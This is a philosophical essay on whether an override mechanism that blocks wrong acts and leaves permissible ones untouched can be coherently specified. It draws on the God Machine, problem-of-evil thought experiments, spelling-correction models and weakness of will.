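# Can a mechanism that blocks unethical actions and leaves ethical ones untouched be coherently specified?

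## What would such a mechanism have to do?

An override mechanism is an imagined device that intervenes whenever a person attempts something unethical and otherwise does nothing. Philosophers have described several similar devices, mostly to ask whether people living under one would still be free, or why a good God would not have provided one. Both questions presuppose that such a device is possible, which is not obvious. Whether it is possible depends largely on what counts as an attempt, what counts as unethical, what happens in place of a blocked act, and what it takes for an act to be left untouched.

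A woman finds a wallet on a station platform, with the owner's name and address inside. Suppose that pocketing it would be wrong, but that handing it in at the ticket office or leaving it where it is would be acceptable. If she does either of the acceptable things, the override mechanism does nothing. If she starts to slide the wallet into her coat, the mechanism prevents her. Her hand might stop, or she might find herself walking to the ticket office. The God Machine, an imagined computer that alters people's decisions, would let her keep the money, because Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, reserve it for gross wrongs such as murder and torture, and petty larceny falls below the threshold.

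### Attempts, verdicts and two conditions

An attempt is what an agent has set out to do, before she completes it. Yaffe (2014), in *Criminal Attempts*, gives a more precise account for the criminal law, on which a person attempts an act when she has an intention that commits her to every condition involved in completing it, and that intention guides her behaviour. The intention guides her behaviour if she would have completed the act had she had the ability and the opportunity and not changed her mind. This test sets aside obstacles, including the override mechanism, so the woman can attempt to steal the wallet even if the mechanism has never let her steal anything.

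The part about commitment matters when someone makes an honest mistake. Yaffe imagines a traveller who reaches for someone else's suitcase, which looks exactly like his own and, through an airline's error, carries his name tag. He has not attempted theft, because his intention does not commit him to the bag's belonging to someone else. A device that tracked only whose property was moving would stop him, but an override mechanism built on Yaffe's account would let him take the bag, at least if theft is the only wrong in question.

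An act is permissible if it is not wrong, and required if every alternative to it is wrong. "Unethical" means wrong and "ethical" means permissible, so many ethical acts are not admirable. The woman deserves no credit for leaving the wallet on the platform, but the mechanism must still let her do it. The fallback is what the agent does in place of a blocked act. She halts in a stopping version of the mechanism and does something permissible in a replacing version.

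With these terms the job description comes down to two demands:

- The blocking condition: no wrong attempt succeeds.
- The non-interference condition: every permissible attempt goes through unchanged.

Blocking unethical actions and leaving ethical ones untouched are each easy alone, so any difficulty lies in doing both. A device that paralysed everyone would let no unethical attempt succeed, and a device that did nothing would interfere with no ethical action.

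The blocking condition, read literally, is also too weak. Suppose the woman has a fourth option, throwing the wallet onto the tracks, which is also wrong. A device that made her throw the wallet whenever she tried to pocket it, and pocket it whenever she tried to throw it, would stop every wrong attempt from succeeding. But it would only replace one unethical action with another, so the condition must also require the fallback to be permissible.

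### A function that meets both conditions

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, supply most of the notation for a formal version. They represent the verdicts of a moral theory by a "rightness function", which assigns to each situation the set of available options that are permissible in it. Write O(s) for the agent's options in situation s, and P(s) for the permissible ones among them. An override mechanism is then a function M that takes a situation and an attempted act a, and returns what the agent actually does:

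M(s,a) = a, if a is in P(s);

M(s,a) = some member of P(s), if a is not in P(s).

M needs the situation as well as the act because the same act can be permissible in one situation and wrong in another, even when only the available alternatives differ. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which it is rude for a dinner guest to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece on the plate, the guest may take the medium one. Once the big piece is gone, the medium one is the biggest and taking it is rude, so a fixed blacklist of acts could not give the right verdict in both cases.

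Such an M exists if P(s) is well defined and never empty. The argument for this is a reconstruction, not a published theorem. For each situation s, choose one member of P(s) and call it f(s). Let M(s,a) be a whenever a is in P(s), and f(s) otherwise. M meets both conditions, because every output belongs to P(s), so the agent never ends up doing anything wrong, and every permissible a comes out unchanged. The requirement that P(s) is never empty is necessary because if the agent can attempt something in a situation where P(s) is empty, M has no permissible action to return.

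On the platform, O(s) contains pocketing, handing in and leaving, and P(s) contains the last two. Two functions satisfy both conditions, one that turns pocketing into handing in and one that turns it into leaving. With two wrong options and three permissible ones, there would be nine such functions, since each wrong option could be turned into any of the three. The conditions do not determine which one to use, so a designer who wants a single device has to add a rule for choosing the fallback, such as "whatever permissible act is closest to the one she attempted", and then explain what "closest" means.

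Where P(s) has only one member, that act is required, and M returns it whatever the agent tries to do. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, developed partly from an analogy between what is obligatory and what is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) notes that the analogy fails at one point, because people can and do violate obligations, whereas whatever is necessary is the case. If M also treats doing nothing as one of the agent's options, an agent under a replacing version of M cannot violate an obligation, and this difference disappears.

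A mechanism that stops wrong attempts must meet a further condition. Let h stand for halting, and let M return h for every wrong attempt. The output then belongs to P(s) only if h does, so halting must be permissible in every situation where the mechanism might act. Halting is permissible on the platform. But suppose that a baby is lying face down in a puddle, where the woman could easily save it, and she steps over it to reach the wallet. Freezing her prevents the theft but leaves the baby to drown. The mechanism has replaced a theft with an omission, a failure to do something she could have done, and the omission is much worse. One can reply that she is no longer omitting anything, since she cannot move. That clears her of blame, but it is a poor defence of a device that left her unable to save the baby.

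### Where the verdicts come from

M takes P(s) as given, and P(s) has to come from a moral theory. M needs only what Dietrich and List call the theory's "deontic content", meaning its verdicts about what is permissible in each situation, and not the reasons the theory offers for them. They cite the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the best forms of consequentialism, Kantian ethics and contractualism essentially agree in their recommendations. If Parfit is right, one mechanism could serve all three schools even if they disagree about why it should block an action.

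Other theories disagree about the verdicts themselves, and one especially important disagreement involves act consequentialism, the view that an act is right only if no alternative has a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out the classic utilitarian form, in which the value of an outcome is the total good for everyone minus the total bad.

A constraint is a moral rule against a kind of act, such as killing, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. In the usual example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth person for their organs. If nothing else is at stake, act consequentialism requires the killing, while a constraint forbids it. Some philosophers treat constraints as absolute, while others think that the need to avoid a catastrophe can override them (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011, *Deontological ethics*).

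How often the mechanism intervenes depends on the moral theory it enforces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) lists among the main motives for rejecting consequentialism the complaint that it makes every act either required or forbidden, leaving no room for the merely permissible. Ties aside, P(s) then has a single member. Suppose that telephoning the owner would do slightly more good than going to the ticket office. An act-consequentialist mechanism would have to turn the woman round on her way to hand the wallet in. It would still satisfy the non-interference condition, since the theory counts the interrupted act as wrong. This is coherent, but a mechanism that stays idle through most of an ordinary day would require a different moral theory.

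### What the argument assumes

The existence argument is short because four assumptions carry nearly all the weight.

The mechanism needs a definite attempt to judge, and it needs one in time to act. The woman glances around for staff, drifts towards the wallet and crouches, but it is unclear at which point she has attempted theft. In *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*, Duff (2012) objects that Yaffe's account is too broad because it gives no plausible way to tell an attempt from "mere preparation". Yaffe concedes that the test is imprecise and thinks nobody can do better. A court can work with an imprecise test because it decides afterwards and with evidence, but the override mechanism has to act before the wallet is in the coat. Acting early still satisfies the blocking condition, but it endangers non-interference, because crouching on a platform is permissible and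 the woman might have changed her mind.

Next, every attempted act must be either permissible or wrong. Defining "permissible" as "not wrong" guarantees this only if "wrong" has a precise boundary. If the wallet were instead a single coin with no name on it, it would be less clear that there is a right answer. The formal argument requires only a set P(s), and a set either contains an act or does not.

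The argument also needs a permissible fallback and a way to identify it. In a strict moral dilemma, every available option is wrong, so the agent is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, "condemned to moral failure". Any mechanism that tries to rescue her would also fail, because it has no permissible option to choose. Standard deontic logic excludes such cases by assuming that there is always some acceptable way for things to go, but critics have contested the underlying principle that obligations never conflict.

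Consequentialists might hope to avoid dilemmas, since one option or another will usually be best. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, even makes the absence of moral dilemmas one of three conditions that a theory must meet to count as consequentialist. But some who call themselves consequentialists accept irresolvable dilemmas because they hold that certain values cannot be compared. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, distinguishes situations where more than one act is obligatory from situations where no feasible act is permissible, and finds the case against the possibility of the first kind much stronger. The override mechanism fails in the second kind, which on this account is harder to rule out.

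Finally, the verdict must not depend on what the mechanism does. M takes O(s) and P(s) as fixed and then acts on them. But an override mechanism removes options, and removing one option can change whether another is permissible, just as taking a slice of cake can become wrong once another slice is gone. Even without a mechanism, ethicists disagree about which acts belong among an agent's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes a dispute over whether facts about how a person would freely act help to settle what she ought to do. Suppose that the woman could take the wallet home and post it tomorrow, but that, left to herself, she never would. Ethicists would disagree about whether she may take it home. If the mechanism would make her post it, it changes the fact whose relevance they dispute.

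### Four ways to fail

Objections to the override mechanism differ in what they would prove, and it helps to sort them by the kind of failure they allege.

A specification can contradict itself. If it requires a permissible output in every situation, but its moral theory allows strict dilemmas, in which every option is impermissible, then no mechanism can satisfy it. The designers would have to relax the requirement or revise the theory.

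A specification can also leave cases undecided, such as the nameless coin or the choice between sending the woman to the ticket office and sending her away empty-handed. The description then fits several devices, or fits none definitely. Further stipulations can fix this, but the repaired version may no longer match what we mean by "unethical" and "untouched", since one can make any vague description precise by changing what it describes.

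Some mathematical functions exist even though no procedure can compute them. For example, every computer program either eventually stops or runs forever, but no single method can correctly determine which for all programs. If the wrongness of an act could depend on questions like that, M would be well defined mathematically, but no machine could carry it out.

Some mechanisms are merely hard to build. It is hard to read an intention from a brain in the half-second before a hand closes, and hard to foresee consequences. Brown treats the outcome of an act as the entire possible world that would result from it, and remarks that an agent is exceedingly unlikely to know which world that would be. A device with no better foresight than the woman's would often misjudge what act consequentialism requires of her, and stop her when it should not. The device would be defective, but the description it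 failed to meet could still be coherent.

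## What versions have philosophers described?

Philosophers who imagine devices of this kind usually give them near-perfect foresight and power, which removes the engineering problems. That leaves choices about what the device detects, when it acts, what it then does, and which acts it covers. These philosophers wanted to make a point about moral praise or about God, not to write a specification. They supplied only as much detail as the point needed, and some of the details they left out matter.

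### Changing the decision

The simplest version is the "freaky mechanism" from the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), which Persson and Savulescu based on a paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, you weigh the reasons on each side and decide to do the right thing. Your brain contains a mechanism that would have forced you to make the right decision if you had started to make a wrong one, but it stays idle because you decide well. They argue that you still deserve praise, because the mechanism played no part in what you did.

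This is a replacing version that works on decisions. On Yaffe's account, an attempt requires an intention that guides behaviour, and the freaky mechanism steps in before the wrong intention exists. The blocking condition therefore holds for deliberate wrongs, because nobody gets as far as attempting one. But the mechanism would not stop careless wrongs, such as a driver running someone over while fiddling with the radio, because the driver never decided to do anything wrong.

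Acting this early also risks violating non-interference. Suppose the woman on the platform is leaning towards keeping the wallet, but would have changed her mind and left it where it was. If leaning counts as starting to decide, the mechanism overrides her. Its only instruction is to produce "the morally right thing", which assumes there is exactly one, but leaving the wallet and taking it to the ticket office were both permissible. The mechanism might send her to the ticket office, even though she would have acted permissibly without it.

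The God Machine applies a similar idea to a whole society. Savulescu and Persson introduced it in a 2012 article, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek in *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. In the story, set in 2050, scientists have modified people's neurons so that each one signals when it fires and responds to light from outside. A worldwide network collects the signals, and a self-teaching computer uses them to follow everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. The computer can alter any of these within nanoseconds without the person noticing. This is rarely necessary, because moral enhancement, by biomedical and other means, has made most people too altruistic and fair-minded to want to do anything terrible.

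In this version, the machine acts only once a person has formed the intention to kill and will inevitably act on it. The would-be murderer then "changes his mind". He feels what seems to be his own revulsion at killing an innocent person and attributes it to his moral education. Since the killing never happens, "inevitably" has to mean that he would have gone through with it but for the machine. This condition is close to Yaffe's test for an attempt. Because the machine acts so late, it does not interfere with people who would have stopped themselves.

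In their 2016 restatement of the idea, Persson and Savulescu have the machine intervene earlier, when someone is about to decide on a grossly immoral act or immediately after the decision. This gives up some of the original version's advantage, because people sometimes abandon decisions they have just made.

The later version can also make the person forget the plan entirely, which is closer to a stopping version because it doesn't supply another plan. Someone who forgets a murder plan while carrying it out still has to do something next, and nobody has specified what. Yet the 2012 article, in Vagena's translation, also describes the machine as substituting acceptable intentions for immoral ones, which would make it a replacing version. The argument about freedom doesn't depend on the difference, but a designer would have to choose between stopping and replacing.

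Neither version improves anyone's character. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone who has lost only freedom of action may keep all their immoral motives but be unable to act on them. Savulescu and Persson likewise deny that the God Machine is a form of moral enhancement. The machine changes a person's decision but not their character, so it may have to correct the same person again.

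### Why the God Machine ignores petty wrongs

The God Machine stops only acts as grave as murder, torture and rape. It leaves people free to commit petty theft, tell small lies and cheat on their partners. Persson and Savulescu's reason is that interfering with someone's freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it. On this view, the interference can be justified to prevent a killing but not the loss of a wallet.

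The restriction also helps them answer the philosopher John Harris, who objected that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. They reply that people could still learn from petty larceny and tax evasion. They think whatever a person might realistically learn from committing graver acts is not worth the harm.

These are reasons for thinking that a wider machine would be unjustified. They give no reason to think it impossible.

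The machine still needs a threshold. In the 2012 story, people disagree about whether it should also stop exam cheating and adultery. In the end it prevents only acts that would send someone to prison, and the prisons close. This rule is fairly definite, but it relies on the criminal law, which does not always match how wrong an act is. Tax evasion can lead to prison in many countries, but the 2016 version does not block it, so the two versions do not cover the same acts.

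Persson and Savulescu add in passing that we may imagine the machine also preventing unintentional killings. This would be a big change, because someone about to kill by accident has made no murderous decision for the machine to detect. The machine would have to predict events in the outside world as well as read minds.

### Changing the world around the agent

Older versions of the mechanism come from the problem of evil, the question of how a good and all-powerful God could allow so much wrongdoing and suffering. A common answer is that God wanted free creatures, and free creatures sometimes do wrong. That answer raises the question of why God does not leave people free and step in when they misuse their freedom.

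C. S. Lewis (1940), in *Divine Omnipotence*, imagined a God who constantly blocks wrong actions. A wooden beam turns soft as grass when someone uses it as a weapon, and the air does not carry lies or insults. He thought the principle, taken to its conclusion, would extend to the brain, which would be unable to form evil thoughts. Lewis wanted to show that the idea is absurd, because freedom of the will would be empty if wrong actions were impossible.

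His argument about matter also bears more directly on whether the device is well defined. He thought people can share a world only if it has a fixed nature that does not change to suit anyone's wishes. If God constantly corrected wrongdoing, all the matter near a wicked man might change without warning. He compared this to chess, where you can let your opponent take back a move now and then, but there is no game if every move can be taken back. So he accepted that God can perform miracles, but thought they must be extremely rare.

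An override mechanism that acts on shared objects can breach the non-interference condition for bystanders. Suppose two people are carrying a beam across a building site, and the man at the front swings his end at a passer-by. If the beam goes soft, his colleague can no longer carry it, although she was doing nothing wrong. A mechanism that acts on the attacker's decision avoids this problem because it doesn't change the beam.

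A more careful designer could soften only the part of the beam that is about to hit someone, and only for that moment. People might learn to rely on this as they rely on glass being breakable. In *Evil for freedom's sake?*, David Lewis (1993) discusses how God might steer people's choices and considers laws of nature "full of special quirks" for very special cases, though he leaves open whether such laws are possible. If they are, the argument about matter is a stronger objection to clumsy corrections than to corrections in general.

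If an evil thought is itself a wrong act, a mechanism that blocks every wrong act has to control brains as well as physical objects such as beams. David Lewis gives the example of someone who spends an hour silently composing an eloquent diatribe against God, which Christians may well consider wicked. A God who rigidly controlled behaviour but left thoughts free would not prevent it.

Steven Boër's *The Irrelevance of the Free-Will Defence* (1978) describes a gentler version. Boër holds that the ability to choose is what matters about free will, and that a person can choose freely without succeeding. God could therefore let people choose as they like and use "coincidence miracles" to prevent the harm they intend. For example, a gun might jam, or a poisoned cup might fall off the table.

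David Lewis compares the same arrangement to a playpen. God could have let Stalin freely do evil but prevented any harm from it, without Stalin ever knowing. But much less would then have depended on Stalin's choices, and Lewis suspects this would have made Stalin's freedom less significant. A defender of free will may have to say that God left millions of people at Stalin's mercy partly to make his freedom more significant. Lewis finds this uncomfortable but is inclined to think it is not absurd.

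Whether a playpen meets the blocking condition depends on what it means for a wrong attempt to succeed. If an attempt succeeds only when the intended harm occurs, no attempted murder succeeds in a playpen. But pulling the trigger is already wrong, so Stalin in his playpen still does evil, even though he has no victims. Because Boër's proposal covers only harms, it also wouldn't block wrongs such as a blasphemous speech that harms nobody who hears it.

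### Freedom only when it is safe

Boër's God lets people choose badly and then limits the damage. David Lewis also considers a strategy he calls selective freedom, in which God acts before people choose. It is easiest to state under Molinism, a doctrine named after the theologian Luis de Molina, which holds that God knows what people will freely do and what they would freely do in situations that never arise. Such a God could leave people free when, and only when, he knows that they will not do evil.

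This version covers every wrong and acts earliest, before the person begins to decide, because it relies on a fact about what they would decide. David Lewis does not specify what people do when they are not free, though presumably God would choose something harmless.

The strategy could fail because God's interventions are part of the circumstances in which people choose. Suppose a man would do evil on the first day God leaves him free, whichever day that is, and never again. If God withholds his freedom on Monday and restores it on Tuesday, the man does evil on Tuesday instead, so God could prevent the evil only by never leaving him free. David Lewis sees no contradiction in patterns like this, but he finds them implausible if they have to link the choices of people on isolated islands who cannot affect one another.

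He then considers several objections and thinks the strongest is that the freedom would be bogus. Suppose that God leaves the woman on the platform free because he foresees that she will not take the wallet. If she is really free, we should be able to suppose without contradiction that she freely takes it. But then God would have foreseen the theft and withheld her freedom, so she would not have taken it freely. This contradiction suggests that she was never free to take the wallet.

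David Lewis replies that we can instead hold fixed God's firm resolve to leave her free. Then if she took the wallet, she would still be free, and God would have been mistaken. This is awkward if God is infallible by nature. But David Lewis thinks we can sometimes reason sensibly about suppositions that conflict with a thing's nature, as when we ask what would follow if Descartes were, or were not, a material being.

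Which fact we should hold fixed depends on how the predictor works. A time traveller who has watched the woman leave the wallet would have seen something different if she had taken it. David Lewis concedes that selective freedom would be bogus if God's foreknowledge worked like that. An expert psychologist predicts from past conditions and known regularities. This kind of prediction leaves the woman's freedom intact, because the psychologist would have been wrong if she had taken the wallet. God's foreknowledge cannot be much like either, at least if it extends to choices that nobody ever makes, and Lewis concludes, "most inconclusively", that we do not know whether the objection succeeds.

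A computer that predicts decisions from the state of people's brains is much more like the psychologist. By the same reasoning, the people it left alone could be genuinely free. The blocking condition requires only that the computer never actually makes a mistake, which could be true even if people were able to prove it wrong.

### Preventing only the worst

James Sterba asks for much less in *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019). He argues that a good God would prevent the horrendous consequences of immoral acts, and leaves lesser wrongs aside. Johnson (2022) gives part of the reasoning in *God's Prime Directive*. If one person intends to kill another, someone's freedom will suffer whatever God does, and the killer's freedom to kill matters less than the victim's freedom to live. God could stop the killer from acting, or let him act but prevent the consequences.

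Johnson illustrates the milder option with an example borrowed from Sterba, a flat tyre that thwarts the killer's plans. The tyre lets the man set out but stops him well before he kills anyone, so whether it blocks only a consequence depends on how we describe his act, as driving across town or as murder.

Sterba also imagines God letting some of the harm through when bystanders could have intervened but did not try, so that people would still have a reason to help one another. The mechanism's effect would then depend on what bystanders do as well as on what the agent attempts, so the same assault might have different results on a busy street and an empty one.

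Johnson thinks the only free-will reply to Sterba that could work is that God must never interfere with free actions. He calls this a Divine Prime Directive, after the rule in *Star Trek* that forbids starship crews from interfering with less advanced civilisations, even to prevent genocide. The directive would also rule out the flat tyre, because people whose plans God thwarts lose the chance to act on their choices and have those actions take effect. Johnson himself rejects the directive because he finds it hard to see why non-interference would always be best, and he thinks nearly all theists would find its implications unacceptable.

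The directive is far stronger than the non-interference condition because it protects wrong acts as well as permissible ones. An override mechanism could stop every murderer by giving him a flat tyre without breaching that condition, provided that the flat tyre did not also prevent a permissible act, such as giving someone a lift.

### Where the versions intervene and what they cover

| Point of intervention | All wrongs, or a very wide range | Grave wrongs only |
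|---|---|---|
| Decision | The freaky mechanism; C. S. Lewis's uncooperative brain matter; selective freedom, as David Lewis describes it | The God Machine |
| Movement | A God who controls behaviour but leaves thought free, as David Lewis imagines | Sterba's God, when he stops the killer from acting |
| Consequence | C. S. Lewis's beam and air; Boër's coincidence miracles, which cover intended harms | Sterba's God, when he lets the killer act and prevents the death |

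Hardly anyone in the middle column proposes blocking every wrong act. The freaky mechanism is an example in an argument about praise. C. S. Lewis thought his version absurd, and David Lewis, an atheist, was asking what a God could do. Boër comes closest, but his God prevents the harm while leaving people free to attempt it. Savulescu, Persson and Sterba argue that intervention would be good, but they confine it to the gravest cases.

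Blocking only grave wrongs makes the mechanism easier to specify coherently. Let G(s) be the set of options in situation s that are not gravely wrong, which includes every permissible option and every petty wrong. The argument that a suitable function exists still works with G(s) in place of P(s), and the requirement that the set is never empty is easier to meet.

Suppose a man has carelessly promised the same evening to two friends, and breaking either promise would be wrong. If this is a strict moral dilemma, P(s) is empty and the override mechanism has no permissible option to return. G(s) still contains both options, so the God Machine can let him choose. It would face the same problem only if every option were gravely wrong, as might be true for a parent who must choose which of two children will die.

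Proponents of different moral theories are also likely to disagree less about G(s). Act consequentialists and their critics may disagree about whether the woman should have telephoned the wallet's owner, but the difference in outcomes would be too small to reach any sensible threshold. They would still disagree about whether the surgeon may kill one patient to save five.

However, the narrower device would not block most of the wrongs that people commit. Its fallback action also need only avoid being gravely wrong, so a device that made every would-be murderer shoplift instead would meet the specification.

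## How far does the comparison with autocorrect hold?

Autocorrect changes wrong words and leaves right ones alone, much as an override mechanism would have to block unethical actions and leave ethical ones untouched. If the two do the same kind of job, there is little reason to doubt that an override mechanism is coherent, however hard it would be to build.

### How a spelling corrector chooses a word

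The standard account of spelling correction is the noisy-channel model, which Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990) applied to typing errors in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*. It treats a misspelling as a message garbled in transmission. The writer intends a word w but types a string x, and the corrector infers the most probable w from x.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer meant w, given that she typed x, is

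P(w | x) = P(w) × P(x | w) / P(x).

P(x) is the same for every candidate word, so the corrector can ignore it and choose the w that maximises P(w) × P(x | w). P(w) is how common the word is, and P(x | w) is how likely someone who meant that word would be to type x.

*Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the typo "acress". Six English words differ from it by one slip, meaning one letter added, dropped or replaced, or two neighbouring letters swapped. Jurafsky and Martin take the word frequencies from a collection of about 404 million words of American English, and the slip probabilities from counts of typing errors.

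| Candidate w | P(w) | P("acress" given w) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | 0.000299 | 0.0000093 | 2.8 |
| actress | 0.0000231 | 0.000117 | 2.7 |
| acres (either of two slips) | 0.0000318 | 0.0000321 or 0.0000342 | 1.0 each |
| access | 0.0000916 | 0.000000209 | 0.019 |
| caress | 0.00000170 | 0.00000164 | 0.0028 |
| cress | 0.000000544 | 0.00000144 | 0.00078 |

Dropping the "t" from "actress" and typing "e" for "o" in "across" both produce "acress", and the first error is about 13 times as likely as the second. But "across" is about 13 times as common as "actress", so the two factors nearly cancel, and "across" is slightly more likely to be the intended word.

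"Across" is the wrong answer, because the writer was describing a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour" had defined her. Jurafsky and Martin therefore replace P(w) with the probability of the word in its context. The two candidates are equally likely to follow "versatile", but "whose" is about 170 times as likely after "actress" as after "across", so "actress" now scores much higher. The human judges in Church and Gale (1991), *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, were also very reluctant to pick a correction until they could see a line or two of the surrounding text.

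Autocorrect is meant to recover a fact about the writer. Church and Gale explicitly assume that the typist knows which words she wants to type and that the noise comes afterwards.

### Errors that are real words

A dictionary check catches "acress", which is not a word, but misses "form" typed for "from", which is a mistake only because the writer meant something else. Pedler and Mitton (2010), in *A Large List of Confusion Sets for Spellchecking*, define such a "real-word error" as a correctly spelled word in place of the one the writer intended. They collected 833 of them, mostly from dyslexic writers, and "form" for "from" was the second most frequent, after "there" for "their".

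A corrector can still look for these errors if it allows that the writer may have typed what she meant. Jurafsky and Martin take the phrase "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. They assume that people type 95 per cent of words correctly. "The" then scores about 35 times as high as "thew", so the corrector changes "thew" to "the". If they had assumed that mistakes were much rarer, the corrector might have left "thew" alone.

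Zesch, Gardner and Bexte (2025), in *Transformer-Based Real-Word Spelling Error Feedback with Configurable Confusion Sets*, did the same with a neural language model. Their program raised 13 apparent false alarms in 10,000 news sentences. One was "a crowd pleasing display form the Pony club Games", where the program was probably right that the journalist meant "from". In another, about an honour for a "county-wide role", both "county" and "country" fitted the sentence, but the writer could have said which was right.

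### Whose standard counts?

Suppose a man texts his brother that he is going to "poisen" the neighbour's dog. Autocorrect rightly changes the word to "poison". A program that changed it to "walk" would be a bad spelling corrector, even though the new message describes a harmless act.

Autocorrect enforces the writer's own standard, whereas an override mechanism enforces the standard of a moral theory. Both devices would intervene in an act that falls short of both standards, but only one would intervene if the act falls short of just one, as an honest mistake can. An override mechanism that blocks only theft would let Yaffe's traveller take the stranger's suitcase he believes is his own. A device modelled on autocorrect would steer him to his own suitcase, because that is the one he meant to pick up.

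The comparison is more likely to hold for weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives Donald Davidson's definition: a weak-willed person does one thing intentionally, believing that she could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. In J. L. Austin's example, the ice cream at a college dinner comes in as many segments as there are diners, and Austin calmly takes two. If he thinks this is wrong, a mechanism that put one back would be enforcing a standard he already accepts.

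The comparison is imperfect even here, because nobody who types "acress" wanted to type it, whereas Austin wanted the second helping. He took it intentionally and for a reason, so the mechanism would frustrate one of his aims to serve another.

Some philosophers deny that anyone freely does what he thinks he shouldn't. Socrates thought nobody knowingly takes the worse course, and R. M. Hare held that someone who sincerely judges that he ought to do something will do it if he can. On Hare's view, a diner who takes two segments either cannot help himself or does not really think he shouldn't. If he cannot help himself, the comparison with autocorrect still works, perhaps better. If he sees nothing wrong with it, the comparison fails. But Hare's view is hard to reconcile with a kind of case that seems common. Michael Bratman's character Sam, deep into a bottle of wine, says he thinks it would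 be best to abstain and goes on drinking.

A designer would also have to decide whether the device should hold people to their judgements or to their intentions. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* describes Richard Holton's alternative account, on which the central cases are failures to act on one's intentions, whatever one now judges best. The two accounts can call for different corrections. Suppose someone resolved last night to confront a colleague but now thinks it would be better not to. He goes against his intention if he stays quiet and against his judgement if he speaks. Holton counts a change of intention as weakness only if the person should not have made it. A device built on his account would therefore need a standard for when people ought to change their minds, and the designer could not get that standard from the intention itself.

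The bigger problem is that a person's own standard may be wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but fails to do it. This is weakness of will by Davidson's definition, so a device that corrected weakness of will would make Huck hand Jim over.

Savulescu, Douglas and Persson make a similar point in *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, using the example of Heinrich Himmler, who reportedly described mass murder as a great burden he had to bear for the sake of future generations. Making him more willing to sacrifice himself for that cause would have brought him closer to his own ideal, but it would not have improved him morally.

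| Case | A device that enforces the agent's own standard | An override mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, if taking two segments is wrong and he thinks so | Puts one back | Puts one back |
| The traveller with the lookalike suitcase | Steers him to his own | Lets him take it, if theft is the only wrong in question |
| Huckleberry Finn protecting Jim | Makes him hand Jim over | Does nothing |
| Himmler ordering murders he believes in | Does nothing | Stops him |

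Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, draws a related distinction between direct and indirect moral enhancement. Direct enhancement brings people into line with what the enhancer believes is right. Indirect enhancement helps them reason better and act on their own conclusions, without settling in advance what those conclusions should be. Schaefer favours the indirect kind and expects it to improve people's conduct in general. A general improvement may be enough for a programme of moral enhancement, but the blocking condition requires that no wrong attempt ever succeeds, so an override mechanism has to be direct.

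### Ulysses and the moral AI

Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. When he hears the song he wants to steer towards it, and the ropes stop him. This arrangement is much closer to autocorrect than the God Machine is, because Ulysses chose the standard and asked for the override himself. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, accepts that such arrangements can respect a person's autonomy. At worst, he says, they are "the tyranny of an earlier self over a later self", and within limits we think people have a right to that.

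A person's earlier and later judgements can conflict, though. If Ulysses still thinks it best to sail past but can't resist the song, the ropes enforce both his earlier judgement and his present one. If the song has changed his mind, they enforce only the earlier one. A device that always enforced the earlier judgement would never let anyone reconsider, while one that always followed the later judgement would untie Ulysses as soon as he asked. The crew avoid this problem because their instructions cover one danger and expire once the ship is past it. A designer could build the same limits into a general device, but the user would have to say beforehand which changes of mind to ignore.

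The ropes are also a crude stopping version, because they keep Ulysses from the helm but would also keep him from helping a sailor who had fallen over. Sparrow suggests he could have drunk too much wine to stand, which has the same drawback. To meet the non-interference condition, the crew would have to leave him free and hold him back only when he made for the helm.

*Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (Savulescu and Maslen, 2015) proposes a computer system that would advise people on the basis of their own values. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) quotes the details. The user gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each value on a list, such as not harming others, legality and environmental protection. The system scores each available act on each value, from 1 if the act upholds it to −1 if the act compromises it, adjusts these scores by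 the user's weights, and recommends the best act.

Savulescu and Maslen give the example of a user who assigns a weight of 1 to not harming others, 0.5 to legality and 0 to the environment. Suppose he wants to get rid of some old paint, and no option would hurt anyone. Pouring it into a river is illegal and bad for the environment, so it scores −1 on both. Taking it to a recycling centre scores 1 on both. If the system adds up the weighted scores, the river gets −0.5 and the recycling centre 0.5, so it recommends the recycling centre. But if he had also given legality a weight of 0, both options would score 0 and the system would not advise against the river.

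The system only gives advice. To turn it into an override mechanism, a designer would have to add a cut-off between acts that are permissible by the user's standard and acts that are not. Without one, the device would block everything except its top recommendation, even acts the user considers acceptable.

The system also adjusts the weights to match what the user does. If someone keeps putting legality ahead of fairness, the system will start to do so too. Jurafsky and Martin describe a similar feature in spelling correctors, which can add a word to the dictionary when the user rejects a correction. Learning from the user in this way works well for surnames but less well for weakness of will, because if a person gives in often enough, the system will treat giving in as one of his values.

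Klincewicz's main objection is that the system is tied to values that may be bad. He imagines a racist called John who sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person and does not report it. John may sincerely give fairness the maximum weight, and the system may then advise him to report the officer. But John thinks fairness does not extend to Chinese people in such cases, so he will ignore the advice. If the system could override him, it would have to enforce either fairness as John understands it or fairness as it really is. The first would leave the abuse unreported, and the second is not what he meant when he set the weight.

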